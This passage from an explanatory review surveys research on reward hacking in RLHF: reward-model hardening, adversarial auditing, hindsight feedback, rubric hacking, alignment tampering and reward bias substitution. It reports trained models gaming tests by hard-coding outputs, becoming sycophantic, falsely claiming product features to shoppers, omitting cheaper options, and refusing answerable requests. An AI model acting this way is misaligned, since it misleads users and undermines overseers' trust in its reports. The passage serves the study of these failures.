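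The code can also help detect reward hacking. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had codes far from those of the starting model's answers. Miao and colleagues measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which scales differences by how much the starting model's codes usually vary. Suppose the code has two independent numbers with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and an answer lies 2 units from the average on both. The squared distance is (2/2)² + (2/0.5)² = 17. If the starting model's codes follow a normal distribution, only 1% of its answers would exceed 9.2, so this one is an outlier. A developer can penalise large distances during training, or stop training when the share of outliers rises.

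The bottleneck keeps information that helps predict the raters' choices, even if it is irrelevant to quality. If raters often choose longer answers, for example, the code may retain information about length. The outlier test may also miss a policy that merely does more of something common in the starting model's answers.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, instead break the score into parts:

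r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θₖΦₖ

Each θ measures how strongly one factor is present in an answer, and each Φ is that factor's weight, which is the same for all answers. None of them can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero, so the score depends on only a few factors. The model also learns a distribution for each θ and Φ instead of a single value, which makes it less likely to fit noise in the raters' choices. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model this way took only 1.3% longer.

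Duan and colleagues compared the three approaches on RewardBench, using small reward models based on Google's Gemma and up to 400,000 comparisons.

| Reward model | Gemma, 40,000 comparisons | Gemma 2, 40,000 | Gemma 2, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.5% | 75.7% | 77.5% |
| Ensemble of three | 65.2% | 77.8% | 78.2% |
| InfoRM | 71.2% | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| Bayesian non-negative | 72.5% | 79.7% | 79.5% |

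Both single-model methods beat the ensemble. The Bayesian model was also much more accurate than an ordinary model when the researchers flipped up to 40% of the labels at random, but random flips are noise, not a bias that many raters share.

A harder test used pairs in which the wrong answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. Without any instruction about length, the Bayesian method lowered the correlation between length and score from 0.49 to 0.12. But accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so the reward model still picked the wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time. A developer who looked only at the correlation would wrongly conclude that the problem was mostly solved.

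Duan and colleagues also trained a policy with the new reward model. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers blind, and the trained policy's answers won 51% of the time and lost 31% against those from the policy before training. This comparison doesn't show how much better the new reward model is than an ordinary one.

### Defences during policy training

A reward model that looks sound on a fixed set of answers can still have weaknesses that a policy learns to exploit. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for these weaknesses in advance. They train a policy called the Hacker to get high scores from a fixed reward model, and a small network called the Auditor to detect the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's activations. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects an exploit, so it has to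 keep finding new ones.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good, so the researchers need a way to pick out the ones that exploit the reward model. They give each answer a suspicion score of (1 − C) × G. G is how far its reward exceeds that of the answer raters chose, divided by the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected answers. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's matches the direction from the rejected answer to the chosen one, and is 1 when the two are the same. If the rejected answer scores 1, the chosen one 2 and the Hacker's 3.5, G is 1.5. The suspicion score is then 1.2 if C is 0.2, and 0.15 if C is 0.9.

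The second stage is ordinary RLHF with an adjusted reward:

new reward = r × A^γ

A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine, and γ sets the severity of the penalty. In a test on 1,000 answers with similarly high rewards, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an answer with an A of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one with an A of 0.21 keeps 4%. The rule works only for positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a fraction would raise it.

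The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The helpfulness scores come from the sycophancy experiment. Gaming means a program hard-codes the expected outputs or tampers with the tests.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Programs that game the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
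| ODIN (aimed at length) | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Adversarial auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

Auditing brought sycophancy and length close to their starting levels and kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness, while the ensemble and InfoRM lost 12 to 14 points of that gain. But the policy still gamed the tests in 18.4% of its programs, almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

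Beigi and colleagues also tested the Auditor on exploits it had not trained on, the closest any of these experiments comes to testing a bias nobody has named. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy worked on a related exploit, long answers, cutting average length from 347 tokens to 178. It worked much less well on gaming, an unrelated exploit, which fell only from 61.3% to 48.2%. Its AUROC for detecting gaming was 0.58, barely better than guessing.

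The researchers say the Auditor outperforms a retrained reward model because it checks continuously during training. That explanation is doubtful because they freeze the Auditor before the second stage, so a policy could in principle learn to get around it too. They also acknowledge that the method may miss exploits that match the raters' own preferences. If raters tended to choose flattery, a flattering answer would have a C near 1 and hardly look suspicious.

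Ono and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and give less weight to scores whose effect on training a small error could reverse. They start from a version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, so an answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average. An error that flips the sign of the advantage makes training promote an answer it should suppress, or the reverse.

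With a linear final layer, the advantage is A = w · (h − average h of the group). Changing the weights w by an amount of size ε can move A by at most ε times the distance between h and the group's average. The smallest change that could flip the sign is therefore:

Δ = |A| / distance of h from the group's average

Training then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two answers both score 0.6 above average, one at a distance of 2 and the other at 12, so their values of Δ are 0.3 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.67 and −1, so training reinforces the first answer less than usual and makes the second less likely, despite its high score. The calculation adds almost no time because it uses activations that the reward model already produces.

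On the summarisation task, the smallest policy's win rate was 60.0%, compared with 21.0% for ordinary training. The method did best in five of the six combinations of model and task. In the sixth it did no better than ordinary training (66.0% against 66.9%), and a rival method reached 78.3%. Gains were largest when the reward model had learned from few comparisons. The results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the gold model to tune every method, and a developer has no gold model.

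With a very small KL penalty (β = 0.001), the gold reward still collapsed. The method also covers only errors of sign, while an inflated score on one answer can raise the group's average and make good answers look bad. It can't detect a bias that is firmly established in the reward model. Δ is never larger than the norm of w, and it reaches that maximum when an answer's lead comes entirely from the features that the final layer weights most. If answer length is among those features, the method will rate a padded answer as especially trustworthy.

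### Named repairs and general hardening compared

A developer can check a repair for a named bias by measuring that bias before and after. Fein and colleagues used this method to show that projection worked for hedging but failed for sycophancy. This approach requires someone to think of each bias, build contrasting answers, and test whether the repair also removes something useful.

General methods don't require anyone to name each bias, but they rely mostly on raters' choices to define a good answer. InfoRM keeps the information that predicts those choices, and the Bayesian model infers a few factors that explain them. The Auditor's examples of genuine answers are ones that raters chose, although Beigi and colleagues also checked them against a measure suited to each task. Such methods can remove noise and quirks of a particular reward model, but they are unlikely to remove a preference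 that most raters share, such as a liking for confident answers. A repair aimed at a named bias adds a judgement from outside the data, for instance that a correct solution shouldn't lose reward for being wordy.

It is also hard to tell from a lower rate of hacking what general hardening has changed. In the comparison by Beigi and colleagues, ODIN, which targets only length, reduced sycophancy slightly more than the ensemble did. Length and sycophancy may share a cause inside the reward model, or both methods may have just weakened optimisation, which would fit the 12-point drop in helpfulness that came with each.

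Bayesian non-negative modelling shows most directly what a hardened reward model rewards, because a developer can inspect the factors with the largest weights. Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 describe some of them. One of the 20 most heavily weighted factors was strongest in poor replies to questions about safety, such as a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Because no weight can be negative, that factor can only raise an answer's score. The hardened model still had this fault, but a developer could now name it, test for it and perhaps project it out.

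## Does it help to change who judges, what they see, or when?

Most of the corrections described so far adjust a score after raters have made their mistakes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that the problem starts earlier, when developers ask for a rating before anyone can know how the advice turned out. If they are right, correcting the reward model afterwards does not fix the cause.

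A person who rates shopping advice at the end of a chat is predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction. Training on such ratings rewards a model for raising expectations, whether or not the purchase meets them. The thumbs-up clicks behind the GPT-4o update probably had the same weakness, since users can click before acting on an answer.

Besides delaying the judgement, a developer can change what the judge checks, or which answers the judge gets to compare.

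### Judging advice after the purchase

Liang and colleagues tested later judgement in a simulated shop. A chatbot sees a table of three products, each with a price and eight features. The customer can't see the features and has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. After the chat, the customer buys one product or nothing. The researchers then calculate the customer's true utility:

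- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 therefore gets 0.77.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model played the customer. It talked to two shops' chatbots, decided what to buy from each, and judged which shop gave better service. With *immediate feedback*, it judged the service right after the chats. With *partial hindsight*, it first learned from a simulator whether its purchases met the requirement. With *oracle hindsight*, it first learned the facts about all the products. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train smaller models as shop assistants.

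The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight with a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they required, because no other outcome scores below zero. These customers were almost perfectly satisfied. Partial hindsight made the average positive but not high, since buying nothing scores 0. With oracle hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together during training.

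The effect partly carried over to other tasks. A Llama 3 model trained only on shopping was also tested on a benchmark that measures how far a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences. Its score was 68.5% before training, rose to 70.0% after training with immediate feedback, and fell from the same baseline to 66.7% after hindsight training.

AI models supplied all the training feedback, so Liang and colleagues also tested the trained assistants with 200 people. Each person did one shopping task with one of two assistants, rated the service, learned whether the purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product.

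| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

Ordinary ratings miss the problem, as the first row shows. A developer with only those ratings would see no reason to prefer the second assistant. The study is less informative about real purchases, because the participants had assigned requirements, read prewritten answers and spent none of their own money.

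### What the simulator has to get right

The method depends on keeping the simulator separate from the conversation. Immediate feedback averages utility over the customer's beliefs after the chat, which the assistant can change. Hindsight feedback averages it over the simulator's predictions, and a developer can keep the assistant from influencing these by leaving the chat out of the simulator's prompt. Liang and colleagues conclude that even an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no incentive to mislead, since nothing the assistant writes can change the simulator's errors. The results with the weaker simulator, which was the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, support this. Utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, a difference that could be due to chance.

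That argument covers only one way the reward can be wrong. The assistant still influences what the customer does, and the reward depends on the simulator's estimate of how that turns out. If the simulator overestimated how often new restaurants succeed, training would reward the assistant for encouraging people to open them. The assistant would be passing on the simulator's mistake rather than exploiting the customer's, but the customer would still lose money.

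The shop was also an easy case, because the simulator mainly had to establish whether a product had a certain feature. Advice about a career or a relationship has consequences that take years and depend on much else. Liang and colleagues derive a bound on what an evaluator misses by looking only N steps ahead:

largest error = γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error in comparing two assistants is at most 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. These bounds assume that every step shown to the evaluator is accurate, which becomes less plausible the further ahead a simulator has to predict. The researchers acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect would need a more elaborate simulation.

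Training on partial hindsight can also reward misleading omissions. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A has them and costs $950, option B has them and costs $770, and the data on option C don't mention them. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that C had adjustable racks. The assistant trained on partial hindsight named A as the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. An evaluator who then learns that A has adjustable racks will be satisfied without learning that B would have saved $180. Oracle hindsight would reveal this, but in real life people rarely learn how the options they rejected would have turned out.

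### Rubrics scored by an AI judge

A developer can tell the judge what to look for instead of waiting for an outcome. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria. An AI judge, called the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. If a criterion describes a fault, the answer earns its weight by avoiding the fault.

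*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical example, in which a 16-criterion rubric is used for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Some criteria check the age range, but others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Another asks for a brief, direct statement of the age range. An answer that met all the criteria would be too long for a parent who wanted one sentence.

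In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways such a reward can fail. The verifier may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the rubric omits something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on medical and science questions, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, checked the results.

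Every 25 training steps, they measured the first failure as the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise on medical questions. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb.

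The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that were not in the answer, or accepted text that was only roughly on topic.

The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.316. The figures for the strong verifier are harder to interpret. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the cases where it credited a criterion and the panel rejected it may therefore be ordinary disagreements.

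A developer who can't afford a panel can use another signal from the study to decide when to stop training. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less likely those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without the rubric. Changes in the gap closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking around the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

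### What the rubric leaves out

For the second failure, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier with those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The paper's table of majority votes, which leaves out ties, gives slightly higher shares (86.3% and 82.2%). The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the reversal is clear in both sets of figures.

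The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics give little weight to avoiding errors. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors and other faults. Suppose a new paragraph earns 6 points on a 100-point rubric for mentioning a treatment, but a false statement in it loses the 4 points for containing no medical errors. The reward still rises by 2 points, and further false statements lose no more points because the answer has already failed that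 criterion.

During training, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The policy met more of the criteria that require something to be present (42.5% of their weight, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those that require something to be absent. Answers that met more presence criteria made more claims overall, including more false ones, but the share of claims that were false was no larger.

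The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the judges without a rubric still had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible, but it penalises the kind of answer that the rubric encourages. Second, no people took part, so the study shows only that the same AI judges give opposite results when asked in two different ways, and patients might agree with neither result. Replacing the weak verifier with a better one did reduce the harm, cutting the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science.

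### Dropping criteria at random

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes rubric hacking as a form of overfitting. Many different rubrics could describe a good answer to a prompt, and training uses only one. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by removing a random part of each rubric at every training step. All the answers that GRPO compares with one another are scored against the same reduced rubric, and evaluation uses the full one. The change needs no extra calls to the judge.

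An example shows why this could discourage tricks. Suppose two answers each lead their group's average by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of four. Dropping half the criteria halves both leads on average, but the first lead becomes either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second is usually near 2, with a standard deviation of 1. An answer that is better in many ways gives training a steadier signal than one that relies on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this mechanism as an intuition and don't claim to have established it.

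They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade the answers every 20 steps on benchmarks outside the training data. These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
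| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the best score, but it slowed the decline that followed. On science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better policy than 600 steps with dropout, so dropout mainly helps developers who can't tell when the score has peaked. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

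The medical gains are also uncertain because most results come from a single run. The researchers repeated only one experiment, which tested a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Dropping half the criteria gave 26.2% in the first run and 23.1% in the second, compared with 23.2% without dropout. A two-point gain could therefore be chance, while the seven-point gain on science is harder to attribute to chance.

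Near-duplicate criteria also limit the method. If three criteria cover the same thing, dropping half at random removes all three only about one time in eight. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which added 0.8 to 2.8 points. Neither version can add missing criteria. If 90% of a rubric's weight rewards presence, most of the weight in a typical random half will too.

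### Which flaws a policy finds first

Real judges have many biases, which makes it hard to trace a policy's behaviour to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted their own biases. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise, or a particular format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each of the four biases, on both medical questions and instruction-following tasks.

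The policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight runs. On HealthBench, training with an unbiased judge raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a judge biased toward self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The time until exploitation began ranged from 68 to 478 steps. Wang and colleagues link this time to how often the feature accompanied good answers early in training, measured as an odds ratio (above 1 if good answers were more likely than bad ones to have the feature).

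| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the more strongly a feature correlated with good answers, the sooner the policy found it. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that training reinforces good answers along with whatever else they contain, so the policy produces the feature more often and has more chances to receive the bonus.

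### A bias that comes with quality

The same process can amplify a feature that no judge likes. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that RLHF usually compares answers written by the model being trained, and that a comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not why. If a model's better answers also promote a brand, raters will choose them for their quality, and the data will look as if raters wanted the promotion. The researchers call this alignment tampering, although it doesn't require the model to intend anything.

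In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the chosen answer mentioned "AI" in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. Human raters produced a similar imbalance (36.1% against 1.3%). Yet when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one that didn't mention "AI" 79.4% of the time.

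The reward model trained on these pairs learned the opposite preference, favouring the keyword in 76.9% of matched pairs. After PPO or DPO, the share of answers with the keyword rose from 19% to 100%. Best-of-16 selection raised it from 20% to 60% and also amplified all nine other biases tested, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a drive for self-preservation.

A fairer judge doesn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues repeated the selection with four public reward models that preferred answers without the keyword in matched pairs, and the keyword still became more common. This follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Suppose a model gives a good answer with the keyword half the time and a poor answer without it the other half, and a reward model that ignores the keyword scores the good answer 1 and the poor one 0. At β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the good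 answer by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, so the share of answers with the keyword rises from 50% to 88%.

A model that never had the habit can also learn it from biased comparisons. Training a Qwen3 model in which the keyword had no link to quality on the reward signal from these pairs raised its keyword rate from 10.0% to 21.4%. With just 5% of such pairs mixed into ordinary preference data, best-of-N selection amplified the keyword about as much as it did with the original data.

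Hahm and colleagues then tried InfoRM, WARM and RRM, three reward models designed to resist hacking. InfoRM is the information bottleneck described earlier. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM trains on extra pairs meant to separate an answer's merits from irrelevant features. The table shows the highest keyword rate and the best win rate against the starting model during PPO.

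| Reward model | Highest keyword rate | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |

The two methods that limited use of the keyword also lost most of the improvement in quality (a win rate of 50% means no improvement). With best-of-N selection, none of the three methods limited it.

Repeating the whole process with fresh comparisons had a similar drawback. By the fifth round, the keyword spread much more slowly, because nearly all the new answers contained it and comparisons between them no longer favoured it. But quality also improved more slowly.

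Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the keyword to quality, and they leave open whether such links form in ordinary training. The sycophancy that Blank and colleagues traced in OLMo 3 suggests that something similar can happen by accident, although there the sycophancy came with better answers from another model rather than from OLMo 3 itself.

The most direct remedy is to break the link between a feature and answer quality before anyone compares the answers. When Hahm and colleagues trained a version of their model whose answers were equally good with and without the keyword, selection no longer made the keyword more common. A developer could try to do the same by adding the feature to some poor answers and removing it from some good ones, but only if someone has already noticed the feature.

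## When one trick is penalised, does another take its place?

Penalising one spurious feature leaves the reward for the others in place. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to a factual question. Answer A is long, hedged and right, B is short, confident and wrong, and C is short, hedged and right. The developer believes the reward model overrates length, so they subtract 0.5 from each score per 100 tokens. The last two columns are calculated with the formula for the optimal policy, using β = 0.5 and a starting model that gives each answer a third of the time.

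| Answer | Tokens | Original score | Corrected score | Share under original score | Share under corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long, hedged, right | 300 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 69% | 23% |
| B: short, confident, wrong | 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 25% | 64% |
| C: short, hedged, right | 120 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 6% | 13% |

The correction shortens answers as intended, but the share of right answers drops from 75% to 36%. The average answer shrinks from 238 tokens to 149, and A's lead over C, the other right answer, falls from 1.2 to 0.3.

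The reward model had overrated confidence from the start, since it scored B 0.7 above C. Originally, A's length bonus outweighed B's confidence bonus, but the penalty removed that advantage. Subtracting a further 1.0 from confident answers would make A score highest again, but the developer would first have to know about the confidence bias.

Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. It occurs only when a reward model relies on several spurious features and those features tend to occur together, or to exclude one another, in the answers. Length and confidence are a likely pair. Zhang, Das and Zhang found in 2025 that models can write more when they are unsure, because they qualify and elaborate. A length penalty discourages those qualifications, which reward models already tend to score lower. Similarly, Li and colleagues found in 2023 that training an image classifier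 to ignore one labelled shortcut made it rely more on another, unlabelled one.

### A length penalty in training

To see whether substitution happens in RLHF, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on general instructions. The reward was the score from Skywork Llama 8B, one of the five reward models in the audit described earlier, minus λ points per 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 and 8, with four runs of 600 steps at each value.

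They then asked every policy 1,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and had it estimate the probability that each answer was right. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. To measure sycophancy, they challenged each policy's answers and counted how often it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
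|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the larger penalty, answers were 17% shorter than with no penalty, and MMLU accuracy held steady. But the policy answered far fewer trivia questions correctly while stating slightly more confidence, and its confidence became a less reliable indicator of which answers were right. Sycophancy did not change significantly. Without a penalty, all the trivia measures stayed close to their starting values, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning by itself.

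The gap between the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Of those 19 extra points, 15 came from a fall in accuracy and 4 from a rise in confidence. Being wrong more often with no drop in confidence is harmful, but it is weaker evidence that optimisation had shifted to raising confidence than a large rise in confidence would have been.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. At λ = 8, the 95% interval for trivia accuracy is 29% to 52%. Sampling error on 1,000 questions would account for only about 3 points either way in a single run, so the four runs must have differed a good deal. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy are within or close to the margin of error.

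Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test the proposed mechanism by checking whether confidence influenced the reward more among the trained policy's own answers. They also did not count refusals. If the penalised policy declined more questions, its accuracy would fall without any increase in false claims, though they consider this unlikely. They measured accuracy on trivia but trained the policy on general instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the quality of its answers to those instructions changed.

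An earlier experiment points to a different substitute, excessive caution. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), Miao, Zhang and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO and a similar length penalty. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was that policies refused requests they should have answered. The evidence for this fault consists of examples, with no count of refusals under an unpenalised reward.

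### Two questions that sort the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies trained from the same starting model with the same β, one on the original reward and the other on the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward rose and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
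|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The opening example is harmful substitution, because the share of right answers fell by 38 points while the share of confident answers rose by 38. The training run at λ = 8 is also harmful substitution if trivia accuracy is used as the measure of true reward.

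Success with side effects is the outcome most easily mistaken for full success. For example, a length penalty might remove so much padding that answers improve overall, even though they also become too confident. The next round of training would then start from a more overconfident model.

When the true reward falls, the developer can repeat the comparison with several weaker corrections. If any of them does better than no correction, the original correction was too strong. In the opening example, no strength helps, because B is the shortest answer and any length penalty makes it more common. Even a penalty of 0.1 per 100 tokens lowers the share of right answers from 75% to 67%.

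A weakness of the taxonomy is that it counts a change in either direction. In the experiments by Beigi and colleagues described earlier, the length correction ODIN lowered both sycophancy and helpfulness compared with ordinary PPO. If helpfulness is the true reward, this would be classed as harmful substitution, although those results don't show a new trick replacing the old one. A useful report therefore has to give the direction of each change as well as the label.

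Someone also has to decide which features are spurious. The taxonomy excludes changes in features that carry some real information about quality. For example, if a length penalty led a policy to use more lists, the change would not count as substitution, even where the lists were useless, because lists sometimes help readers. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their method will therefore miss some cases.

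### Why no audit score can settle it

Most corrections come with evidence from an audit set, such as accuracy on RewardBench or a lower correlation between length and score. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such measure can distinguish between success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the audit set.

The reason is that the outcome depends on how features go together in the answers the starting model writes, and the audit set consists of other answers. Suppose a reward model scores answers as length + confidence + correctness, with each feature in standard deviations from its average, and only correctness matters. The correction removes the length term. If the features of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution, training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with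 the score, divided by β. Removing length from the score therefore has these effects:

change in average confidence = −corr(length, confidence) / β

change in average correctness = −corr(length, correctness) / β

The table applies the formulas to four starting models at β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
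|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model, correction and audit set, so their audit scores are identical. Adding more answer pairs or features to the audit would not help tell the cases apart, because they would still score the same.

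In the published proof, length and confidence are positively correlated in the second and third cases, so the penalty lowers both, yet the third case is still labelled "substitution". If the correlation is negative, as in the table, the penalty raises confidence and the third case matches the ordinary meaning of "substitution". The argument works equally well with either sign.

The theorem shows that audit scores can't guarantee success, but they can still be useful. Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against them. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 with best-of-N and 0.61 with PPO. Accuracy therefore helped predict policy quality, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. Ivison and colleagues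 (2024) compared four reward models and found that the one with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy. However, the four policies were only 1.2 points apart, and each came from a single run.

The proof also relies on a mismatch between the audit set and the starting model. If the audit set contains the starting model's answers and the developer knows β, they can estimate what the trained policy will do by reweighting each answer by exp(r/β). That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, because the audit set will contain few or none of them.

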